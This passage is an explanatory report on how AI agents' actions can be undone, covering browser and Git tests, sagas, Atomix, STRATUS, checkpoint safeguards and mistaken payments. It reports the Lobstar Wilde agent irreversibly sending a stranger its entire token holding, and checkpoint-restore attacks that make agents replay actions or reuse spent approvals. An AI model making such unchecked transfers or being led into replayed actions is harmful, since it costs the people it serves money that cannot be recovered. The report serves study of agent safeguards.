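When an agent closes a browser tab, the person it works for may lose a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed two drafts into test forms that differed in how they saved text, closed the tab, and tried to get the drafts back. They used Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5, and repeated every case.

| How the form kept the draft | Open the address again, all three browsers | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
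|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Storage that belongs to the tab | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Autosave after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| One save, after the first edit | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The rich-text result matters most for an agent, because many web pages for writing emails and documents use this type of editor, and reopening the tab recovered nothing in any of the three browsers. The text may still be recoverable another way, since many real pages save drafts on their own servers, which the study did not test. The gap between Safari and the other two browsers may come from the test setup rather than the browsers themselves, because Safari was operated through its ordinary menus and the others through automation software,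 with different settings.

A draft that could be recovered after its tab was closed could still be lost when the browser restarted. After Chromium or Firefox restarted with the same user profile, the plain text box was empty, and only text that the page itself had saved returned. The registry that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated classifies closing a tab as R3 (hard to recover from), but these results suggest that no single class fits that action.

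Git's staging area, which holds the changes for the next commit, can lose information in a similar way. If a user stages a file and then keeps editing it, the staged version differs from the one on disk. When the agent cleared the staging area and then added the file again, Git staged the newer version from disk. The reset tool had not recorded the previously staged version. When the two versions were the same, adding the file again restored everything.

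Whether a soft reset fully undoes a commit also depends on what else was happening in the repository. In an ordinary case, it restored the branch, the staging area and the files exactly. It did not fully undo a commit that completed a merge, which combines two branches. Before such a commit, Git keeps three marker files recording that a merge is under way and which commit it is bringing in. Making the commit removes the markers, and the soft reset did not put them back. The project's files looked right, but the next commit would have been an ordinary one, with no link to the other branch. The registry had put the commit tool in R1, the class for exact restoration, because of this undo. The paper claims only that this one command fails after a merge, and another procedure might still restore the markers.

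Each of these Git and database results comes from two sample texts, and an exact repeat gave the same outcomes, so the failures are real and repeatable. But the study covered 16 scenarios and six tools, chosen to test particular claims in its registry, so its results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are across the whole registry.

### Side effects, expired windows and outside observers

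When the agent created a SQLite table with automatically numbered rows, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count. Deleting the agent's table left the internal one behind, empty. That side effect was harmless, but one in a live business could be much worse. If a company's program emails a customer whenever an order changes, restoring the old order would send a second email without recalling the first. The tests had no connections to programs like this, so they provide no results on this kind of failure.

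An undo window can be too short to use. Databases let a user group changes into a transaction and cancel them with a `ROLLBACK` command before making them permanent. The tool that changes data in SQLite made each change permanent before it returned an answer to the agent, so the agent could not cancel a mistake it noticed afterwards. Other windows close later, without any obvious sign. By default, Claude Code deletes its saved file versions about 30 days after a session last saved one, and a rewind after that can end with a message that it restored nothing.

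The experiments exclude outside observers by design, since every test ran on the researchers' own machines with invented data. The Git results therefore apply only to commits that have not left the agent's machine. If an agent commits a file containing a password and pushes it to a public repository, another commit can remove the file from the latest version, but the password stays in the history and anyone may have copied it, so the owner has to change the password.

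## Systems that undo a chain of agent actions

Git can undo a commit and SQLite can undo a change to its own tables, but no single command can undo a business trip that an agent arranged through an airline's website, a hotel's booking system and an email account. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper that applies database ideas to agents, explains that a database can undo a transaction's writes because they all go to one storage engine, while an agent's task can touch files, databases, configuration settings and web services, each with its own way of keeping old versions, or none.

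The paper proposes attaching a task's identifier to each of its tool calls. A coordinating program could then look up everything the task changed, restore saved versions where they exist, and run compensating actions for the rest. It would also have to preserve other agents' changes to the same data. This is still a research agenda, and the paper leaves open when the program should roll back and when it should let the agent fix the problem itself.

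### The saga

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to undo a long chain of steps in 1987, for database jobs that ran so long that they held up everyone else. They called it a saga. The job consists of steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and each step has a compensating step *C*. If the chain fails after step *j*, the system runs

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

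The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that opens an account and then deposits money in it must withdraw the money before it can close the account.

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to arrange a visit to a client, with a product sample to arrive by courier the same day. The agent books a flight for €400 and a hotel for €250, then emails the client to say that the consultant and the sample will both arrive on Thursday. The courier company then rejects the booking. Without the sample the visit is pointless, so the agent works back through the chain (all amounts are invented):

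| Step | What the agent did | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booked the flight, €400 | Cancels it, €320 back | €80 fee |
| 2 | Booked the hotel, €250 | Cancels it, €200 back | €50 fee |
| 3 | Emailed the client | Sends a correction | The client has read the first email |
| 4 | Tried to book the courier | None needed | Nothing, if the booking really failed |

The saga worked as designed, but the consultant has lost €130. The client may have moved another meeting to keep Thursday free, and the correction will not undo that change.

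The "if" in the last row matters because an action can succeed even when the agent sees an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost, so the agent pays again. In the example, a lost reply would mean that the agent cancelled the trip while a courier was still on the way. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the provider recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. It works only if the provider supports it, and agent designs have not systematically adopted such techniques.

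### Holding back the email

The consultant could have avoided the email problem by having the agent write to the client last. That is easy when a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance, but an agent often chooses its next step as it goes. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and controls when each action becomes final. Someone first writes a short adapter for each tool, which names the resource a call touches and puts the action into one of three main classes:

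- **Reversible** actions, such as a database write or a refundable booking, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix runs their compensations in reverse order, like a saga.
- **Bufferable** actions, such as a change to data held in memory, wait in a staging area. If the task fails, Atomix discards them.
- **Irreversible** actions, such as emails and bank transfers, wait at a gate. The agent gets a message that the action is in the queue, and the email goes out only when the whole task commits, meaning that it becomes final.

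In the consultant's case, the courier's rejection would abort the task while the email was still held at the gate, so the client would never see it. The €130 in fees would remain, because the flight and hotel bookings happened immediately, and Atomix would report the fees as unresolved. However, the agent can't hold the email until the end of the task if it needs the client's answer to continue.

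Atomix must also handle several agents working at once. It gives each piece of work an epoch, a number from a counter that only goes up. For every resource it keeps a frontier, which shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. Once an agent has finished adding actions to a task, Atomix seals the task, *T*, and lets it commit only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ read or may change,}$$

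where *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among the task's reads and actions. Say one agent is changing the address on a customer's order at epoch 7 while another is cancelling the same order at epoch 8. The order's frontier cannot reach 8 until the address change has finished, so the cancellation waits, along with its confirmation email. Atomix then finds that the order has changed since the second agent read it, aborts the cancellation and lets the agent try again with the new address in view.

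Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by making tool calls fail at random while a GPT-4.1 agent worked through the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated shop customers. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or leftovers. In a separate test, they used a real message sink, where nobody could take back a delivered message, and set up 500 sends that should never have gone out, for example because a later step failed. The table compares Atomix with four of the alternatives. In try-confirm-cancel, a tool first makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it.

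| Method | Clean successes with 30% of calls failing (30 tasks) | Wrong messages sent (500 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Save the agent's state and replay from it | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

Atomix leads replay by one task in the first column, 17 to 16, and a larger comparison of 114 runs with fewer faults was also a statistical tie. The two methods differ in the messages they send, because replaying the agent's steps can send an email again. Like Atomix, try-confirm-cancel stopped every wrong message, but the researchers counted about 50 lines of code per tool for it, against 17 for Atomix. All the methods delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out.

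The 7% may not apply to sagas in general, because the researchers wrote simplified versions of the rival methods inside their own test program and chose failure rates to stress the methods, not to match how often real tools fail. The result on messages is firmer, since no compensation can recall a message from the sink.

Atomix depends on the adapters being correct. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately misclassified irreversible actions, and Atomix released one in 17 of 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is valid. In another test, it committed all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a check, which stopped all 22. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as transfers to two banks, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the second fails, Atomix can only record that the first went out.

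### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Undo is easier when one platform controls everything the agent changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that repair cloud services, mostly on Kubernetes, a platform for running software across many machines. An operator describes what should be running, and Kubernetes adjusts the machines until they match. STRATUS can therefore undo a change by giving Kubernetes the earlier description.

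STRATUS has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair, and only one of them may change the system at a time. Before a repair, it measures how bad the state *s* of the service is:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|.$$

*A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service guarantees and *L* the set of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts, and a total crash has infinite severity. If every weight is 1, six alerts, four broken guarantees and five unhealthy machines give a severity of 15.

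The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. STRATUS records each change on a stack, along with the state it replaced. If the severity at the end is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded states, newest first. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a software upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. An upgrade with a faulty version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes it, returning the severity to 15.

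Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule no repair leaves the severity above its starting value. The proof is sound, but it assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which is hard to achieve. STRATUS tries to meet this assumption by refusing any action that has no undo, or by replacing it with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers admit that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. The guarantee also covers only what the other agents see between repairs, so customers using the service during the faulty upgrade would still have experienced severity 30.

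Another weakness of the measure is that none of its three terms counts lost data. The docrocket-mad database on Railway was running normally after a command emptied it, so a repair that emptied a database might raise no alert, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

The evaluation used emulated cloud systems with deliberately introduced faults. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in the benchmark AIOpsLab (69.2%), against 46.2% for the best alternative, and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50%), against 9.2%. On AIOpsLab, it solved nine problems when it undid each failed attempt before trying again, three when it retried without undoing, and two when it could make only one attempt. Thirteen problems is a small set, but the gap is wide, probably because each failed repair left a messier system for the next attempt.

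The ITBench score is more suspect because STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting the failing parts. This worked because the benchmark's fault did not come back after a restart, whereas a real misconfiguration would. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, classifies the STRATUS results as benchmark evidence and lists four other agent systems whose operators report using them in production.

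### The reversibility ratio

Atomix and STRATUS handle actions one at a time. Zhai and colleagues score a whole task, using their four classes of action: no change to the world (I), reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X).

The reversibility ratio ρ of a task *T* is the share of its available tools that fall in I or R:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools in I or R}}{\text{number of tools available for } T}.$$

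Suppose the consultant's agent has eight tools. Two search for flights and for hotels (I), two save and delete a draft itinerary (R), and four book a flight, book a hotel, book a courier and send an email (K, following Zhai and colleagues' grading of email). The ratio is 4/8, or 0.5.

Zhai and colleagues then claim that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* with an unavoidable cost if the user changes their mind, which would be six in a run of twelve. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the ratio counts tools rather than how often each is used. The consultant's agent could easily make eight searches and four bookings. Adding eight more search tools would raise the ratio to 12/16, or 0.75, without making any booking easier to cancel. The ratio is still a quick way to compare two sets of tools before an agent starts work, but it shouldn't be used to predict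 how many of the agent's actions will have an unavoidable cost.

The paper's stronger contribution is a rule for how far back to go. If the user changes the instructions partway through a task, the agent finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with them, returns to just before it and continues from there. In 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for starting over. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 against 3.17 for starting over, as scored by another model on a scale of 1 to 5. Continuing without undoing anything scored 2.78.

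However, the rule can undo too much. If the client asks for a different hotel after the agent has also booked the courier, the agent keeps the flight but cancels the hotel and the courier, then books the courier again. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about cost, this is the cheapest point to return to. They don't compare it with cancelling only the hotel, which a person would do.

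### Restoring the agent but not the world

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's own state so that a long task can resume after a crash. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment has no record of that payment and may well make it again. An idempotency key may not prevent this, because the agent writes the request again and can attach a new key, which makes the repeat look like a new payment.

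*ACRFence* (2026) treats this as a security problem, since an attacker who can trigger a restore may be able to make an agent repeat an action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks resume work, names the two attacks that ACRFence addresses. In action replay, the restored agent repeats something it has already done. In authority resurrection, it gets back a permission it has already used up, such as an approval for one purchase.

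ACRFence keeps a log of every irreversible call, outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change from run to run, such as timestamps, and compares those that show intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail differs, ACRFence blocks the call and requires the agent to open an explicit new branch of the task. If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent first.

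If the consultant's agent were restored to a point before it wrote to the client, it would then not send a second email, provided that the model recognised a reworded message as the same one. It is not known how often the model would get this wrong. *Resume Means Resume* describes the evidence for the threat as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

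A related problem arises when an agent repeats a step after later steps have already used its result. *DART* (2026), which presents a system for deciding which steps an agent may safely roll back, found in tests that saved checkpoints were necessary but not sufficient. The software also needs a rule for refusing a rollback that would invalidate finished work.

### When the compensation is wrong

Every system in this section needs instructions for undoing each action. Building undo into the software that runs agents goes back at least to GoEX, a 2024 design by Shishir Patil and colleagues, which relied on tools that could support undo. Writing an undo for every tool by hand is slow, so SagaLLM (2025), by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, has a language model write the undo steps when it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

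The model that made the mistake may also write the wrong compensation for it. For example, a compensation that looks up a hotel booking by the guest's name instead of the booking number could cancel a room the consultant had booked for another week. The hotel's system would report success, so the agent would have no reason to check.

No direct count of such errors exists for SagaLLM, but a benchmark comparison by Kang and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It included a simplified saga method modelled on SagaLLM. Across 18 combinations of model and type of customer-service task, this method's average score was higher than the unprotected agent's in seven and lower in eleven. The largest drop was in retail tasks with the model gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.211. The scores measure finished tasks rather than harm avoided, and Kang and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced SagaLLM,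 so the comparison provides little evidence about whether SagaLLM's compensations were correct. It does show that adding a saga can make an agent complete much less of its work.

A person can write the undo actions, or compensations, instead of a model, but people make mistakes too. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately left out compensations, 35 of 200 trials left an irreversible effect behind, although Atomix raised an alert. They also made compensations fail at random. At the highest failure rate, 43 of 600 tasks ended with leftover effects, and Atomix labelled every one correctly. In a similar run with the labelling switched off, it reported 36 unclean tasks as clean. These tests covered compensations that fail. A compensation that runs without error but cancels the wrong room would presumably still count as clean.

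Testing compensations beforehand would catch some of these mistakes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company software, proposes running each plan in an isolated copy of the system first and checking that its compensations have no side effects. That could expose the hotel mistake if the copy contained the consultant's other booking.

*Always-On Agents*, a survey that doesn't claim to cover the entire field, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It calls rollback the rarest capability in the cycle by which agents store and use information. It counts half-finished purchases, and who authorised them, among the things an agent should keep track of. A saga needs both records before it can start, because it has to know what to cancel and on whose behalf.

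## Citibank's Revlon payment and other mistaken transfers

A saga can cancel a flight because the airline allows cancellations, but most payment methods offer nothing similar once the money has arrived. A sender who made a mistake must ask for the money back, and the outcome depends on who received it. In the best-documented case, which involved human error and no AI, Citibank sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020, when it meant to send about $8 million in interest.

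### How the money left the bank

The fullest account is *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which took most of its facts from the trial judge, Jesse Furman. Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and did not have to repay it until September 2023. As the loan's administrative agent, Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest that had built up so far.

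Citibank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, but redirect the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal account called a wash account. Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless staff overrode it. To do so, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, but they entered it in only one.

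Three people had to approve the payment, and all three believed that setting one field was enough to keep the principal in the bank. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. A correct payment would have produced the same warning, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, and the employee clicked "yes". Flexcube wired out $7.8 million of interest, which Revlon had supplied, and $894 million of principal, which was Citibank's own money.

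The same employee noticed the discrepancy the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. His colleagues first suspected a software fault. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 that afternoon, roughly 20 hours after sending it.

### The lenders who kept it

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned around $385 million. Ten managers, acting for another 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong motive to keep the money, because Revlon looked insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender who returned $1 million would have been left with a claim worth perhaps $250,000.

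Citibank sued the ten managers between 17 and 20 August. Furman promptly ordered them not to move the money, and they agreed to keep the order in force until trial. The freeze probably mattered as much as any later ruling, because without it the managers could have paid the money out to their own investors, and Citibank might have had much less to collect even if it won.

Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake must normally return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. The managers invoked an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted the exception in *Banque Worms* (1991), after a bank sent nearly $2 million to a customer's lender even though the customer had changed its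 instructions. The loan was due, so the lender kept the money. The judges wanted recipients to be able to treat wire transfers as final.

In February 2021, Furman ruled for the managers. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman thought it reasonable to assume that the payments were deliberate, because one of the world's most sophisticated banks was unlikely to make an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion. Such mistakes may be less rare than he supposed. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counted five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars. The count may include Citibank's payment, and the paper's author had a connection with a brief that urged the appeals court not to put finality ahead of fairness.

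The appeals court reversed Furman's decision on 8 September 2022, for two reasons. One was that the loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not entitled to the money when it arrived. The other was that the managers had notice of the mistake. The judges did not ask whether the managers honestly believed in the payment, or even whether that belief was reasonable. They asked whether a prudent person who stood to lose by being wrong would have checked. They found four warning signs:

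- The loan agreement required advance notice of an early repayment, and the lenders had received none.
- Revlon did not appear to have anything like $900 million.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the loan for far less on the market.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had launched an offer meant to avoid having to repay this same loan early.

Any of the ten managers could have found out whether the payment was a mistake by calling Citibank, but none did. Six of them did not notice the extra money until Citibank wrote to them.

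Senders still face a large risk after the ruling. If Citibank had made the same mistake in September 2023, when the loan was due, it could well have lost the $500 million, because the lenders would have been entitled to the money and would have had fewer signs that the payment was a mistake.

Citibank did not get all its money back immediately after winning the appeal. Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reported that the last of the ten managers had agreed to pay by 16 December 2022 and that Furman dismissed the case the following Monday, giving the parties 60 days to reopen it if the settlement failed. About three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned by then, according to the lawyers' letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022).

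The recovery took 28 months, and the result was closer to compensation than restoration. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Citigroup in Talks to Recoup Errant $500 Million Revlon Loan Payment* described proposed terms under which Citibank would hand over interest and instalments of principal to the lenders. But Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, so the lenders' claims were now against a bankrupt company. The payment was R3, hard to recover, on Waghmare and Sufi's proposed scale. Citibank recovered it because it knew who the recipients were, a US court had jurisdiction over them, and the freeze kept the money where it was.

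### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an AI agent made a much smaller mistaken transfer that nobody could reverse. According to Minfin's *Торговый ИИ-бот случайно перевел пользователю токены на $250 000* (2026) ("AI trading bot accidentally transfers $250,000 of tokens to a user"), Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had given the agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The wallet also held about 52.4 million Lobstar tokens, or 5% of the total supply. A stranger had created this cryptocurrency in the agent's name.

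A user of the social network X replied to one of the agent's posts, claiming that his uncle had tetanus and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him all 52.4 million tokens.

No one could cancel the transfer because Solana has no operator with the power to do so, whereas stock exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades. Solana's computers confirm a transfer within seconds, and after that only the person who controls the receiving address can send the tokens back. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* ("Crypto AI agent mistakenly gave a beggar $442,000 instead of $350 in Lobstar tokens") reported, from blockchain records, that the recipient sold everything in about 15 minutes. After that, the tokens belonged to buyers who had paid for them.

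### What the tokens were worth

Reports put the loss at $40,000 to more than $500,000, mostly because they measure different things. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them. After the story spread, the price rose and they were worth about $442,000, according to ITC.ua. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* later put them at almost $550,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 from them.

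That last gap comes from selling a lot in a thin market. Many small tokens trade against an automated pool, a program that holds some tokens and some money and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the commonest design, a pool holding *x* tokens and *y* dollars pays someone who sells it *q* tokens

$$\frac{y\,q}{x+q}$$

dollars, ignoring fees. Take an invented pool with 10 million tokens and $48,000. The price is $0.0048 a token, so 52.4 million tokens are worth about $251,500 on paper. But selling them all pays only 48,000 × 52.4 / 62.4, or about $40,300, because every sale lowers the price of the next. By the end, the price has fallen by about 97%. The real pool may have looked different, but a market of roughly this size would explain both reported figures.

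The token's changing price also makes it hard to say what undoing the transfer would have meant. To return the 52.4 million tokens a few days later, the recipient would have had to buy them back for several times what he had earned. If he had instead returned the $40,000 from the sale, the agent's wallet would still have been missing almost all the tokens. Citibank did not have this problem because each returned dollar was worth the same as the one it had sent.

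### Conflicting accounts of the mistake

Minfin relayed a theory from a user on X that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, and that an interface error multiplied the figure by a thousand. Pash gave a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He wrote that a restart had wiped the agent's working memory, so it had no record of the tokens it had been given. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for the man, checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, and sent everything in the wallet. According to SolanaFloor's summary of his account, the restart resulted from a crash caused by a tool whose name was too long. The crash prevented the program from saving the conversation, but the agent's long-term notes survived.

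Pash's version explains why the agent sent its entire balance, which a simple slip of the decimal point does not. If the agent had intended to send 52,439 tokens and a bug had added three zeros, the amount would have matched the wallet's contents only by coincidence. ITC.ua reported a variant that avoids this problem and is compatible with most of what Pash wrote, in which the agent misread its balance in millions as thousands.

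Other accounts are less useful. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, blames a misreading of the man's request, although both the agent's posts and Pash's account describe an intended small gift. Edge & Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, a software company's blog post, reports that Pash's review ruled out prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. The post also leaves open whether the whole episode was marketing. The blockchain can't settle that question because it confirms only that the tokens moved, but the suspicion is fair, since the agent called the story its best advertising campaign and the token's price rose afterwards.

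### Mistaken credits on an exchange's own books

Whether a mistake is reversible depends on more than the currency. In the same month, the South Korean exchange Bithumb credited customers with bitcoin by mistake and reversed most of the credits. It could do so because an exchange usually keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets and records each customer's share in its own database. A mistaken credit changes only that database, not the blockchain, so the exchange can correct it without anyone's consent.

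The exchange loses that power if the customer withdraws the bitcoin to a private wallet, and is then in the same position as Pash. If the customer sells the bitcoin to another customer, the exchange must either cancel a sale that the buyer made in good faith or bear the cost itself. Similarly, the databases in the earlier cases were easy to restore from an old copy only until somebody had done later work.

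### When a payment becomes final

A payment is final once the sender alone can no longer cancel it. The table shows when payments usually become final in the United States.

| Method | Who can reverse it | Within what time | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The cardholder's bank, after the cardholder disputes the charge | 60 days from the statement under federal law; card networks often allow longer | Unauthorised use, a wrong amount, or goods that never arrived |
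| Bank debit | The payer's bank, or the company that sent the debit | About 60 days for a consumer; five banking days for the company | The consumer did not authorise it; for the company, a duplicate, wrong amount or wrong account |
| Wire | The sender, until its bank acts on the order; then only with the cooperation of the banks involved, or through a court | Often minutes for the sender; months or years in court | Any reason at first; later, an unauthorised order, a duplicate, a wrong recipient or too large an amount |
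| Instant payment | Nobody, though the sender's bank can ask for the money back | Final within seconds | The recipient agrees |
| Blockchain transfer | Only whoever controls the receiving address | Final within seconds to about an hour, depending on the network | The recipient agrees, or a court finds and compels them |

Card payments and bank debits are easier to reverse than wires or bitcoin payments because the recipient has agreed in advance to allow reversals. A shop that accepts cards, for example, agrees that its bank may take the money back after a dispute. Recipients of wires and bitcoin have usually made no such agreement. Sellers often prefer payments that buyers can't reverse, because a dishonest buyer could otherwise take the goods and then reverse the payment.

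A consumer can therefore get money back from a bank even when the original payment is final. If a thief makes an instant payment from someone's account, the bank may have to refund the customer even though it can't recover the money from the thief.

### The US rules on mistaken payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted as their law on wire transfers, covers most payments between businesses. If a company's agent orders a $120,000 wire to a supplier instead of $12,000, the company generally has to pay the full amount and then recover the extra $108,000 from the supplier under the ordinary law of mistaken payments, as Citibank did with Revlon's lenders.

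Article 4A shifts the loss to the bank if the company and the bank had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. They might require a special code on any order above $50,000. If the agent's order has no code and the bank sends it anyway, the company owes only the $12,000 it intended to pay, and the bank has to pursue the supplier for the rest. The company must also watch its account and report the error within a reasonable time, at most 90 days, or it may become liable for the bank's losses. But if the company lets its agent add the code by itself, the procedure won't catch the agent's mistakes.

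Regulation E, a federal rule for consumers, covers debit cards, bank debits and most instant payments from personal accounts, but not ordinary wires. A customer has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error on it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime. Errors include unauthorised transfers and transfers the bank carried out incorrectly. Regulation E does not give customers a general right to cancel payments they authorised.

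This scheme doesn't fit an agent's mistakes well. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the customer. It generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the customer gave a card or password, until the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when that person exceeds the customer's instructions. If a mother lends her son a debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

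A bank could argue that an agent using a customer's password is in the son's position. The customer could reply that a program is not a "person", but that may not help, since a transfer by the customer's own software might count as a transfer by the customer. In the cryptocurrency case *Quoine v B2C2*, the courts considered the related question of whether an automated deal binds the person whose program made it.

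### Banks' restrictions on agents in late 2026

Several large US banks decided to limit agents' access before those questions were answered. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* summarised reports of 22 October 2026 that Morgan Stanley had blocked third-party agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America were restricting them. Citi did not allow such agents to log into customers' accounts or make transactions, but it allowed some read-only access through approved providers. An agent with read-only access can check a balance or prepare a budget, but cannot make a payment that someone later has to reverse.

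Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, which made it hard for banks to tell the agent from the customer. Some agents had also contacted bank call centres or appeared to act on their own. The restrictions look like a precaution, since the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, as IBTimes UK pointed out. A source familiar with Morgan Stanley told Reuters that the bank had not seen rogue agents in its systems. Charles Schwab was also blocking unauthorised agents, but its chief executive said the number blocked was not high.

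Caution may not be the banks' only motive. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, said there was "no undo button on a wire transfer". He also said that banks profit from cash that customers leave in accounts paying little interest, and that an agent could move this cash to wherever it earned most. That would give banks a reason to block even agents that never made mistakes. However, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to have a human authorise any money leaving an account. The profit motive doesn't explain that requirement, since a customer could still approve a move to a better rate.

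In November, banks also began warning customers that they could have to pay for AI agents' mistakes. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that Ally Bank had warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, and could cause large losses. Chase warned that authorised transactions might not be reversible. Citi changed its online user agreement to make customers responsible for what third-party agents do in accounts the customers have let them access. The retailer Target adopted a similar rule, which treats an agent's purchase as authorised by the customer.

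Such terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, as Black Enterprise noted. The statute behind Regulation E also bars agreements that waive the rights it grants consumers. If a stranger steals the login that an agent uses and empties the account, a clause about agents should not deprive the customer of a refund required by law.

The protection is much weaker when the customer's own agent pays the wrong person or sends too much. If courts treat the agent like the son with the debit card, Citi's clause mostly repeats the existing rule, under which the customer would get no refund anyway. Target's term could matter more, because a customer who bought through an agent may find it harder to dispute the charge as unauthorised, though they could still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. In October, Bank of America was still drafting its own rules on who should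 pay when an agent sends money by mistake.

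## Knight Capital and the cancelling of mistaken trades

Citibank needed the lenders' agreement or a court order to recover the Revlon money. A stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade itself, usually on the same day, even if the other party objects. US exchanges use this power sparingly. When the broker Knight Capital mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares on 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled trades in six stocks and let the rest stand.

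An order is an offer to buy or sell, and the sender can withdraw it until somebody accepts. Acceptance turns it into a trade, which binds both sides. Someone who regrets a trade can ask the exchange to cancel it, or can make the opposite trade at whatever the market price is by then.

### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trading

The sequence of events comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

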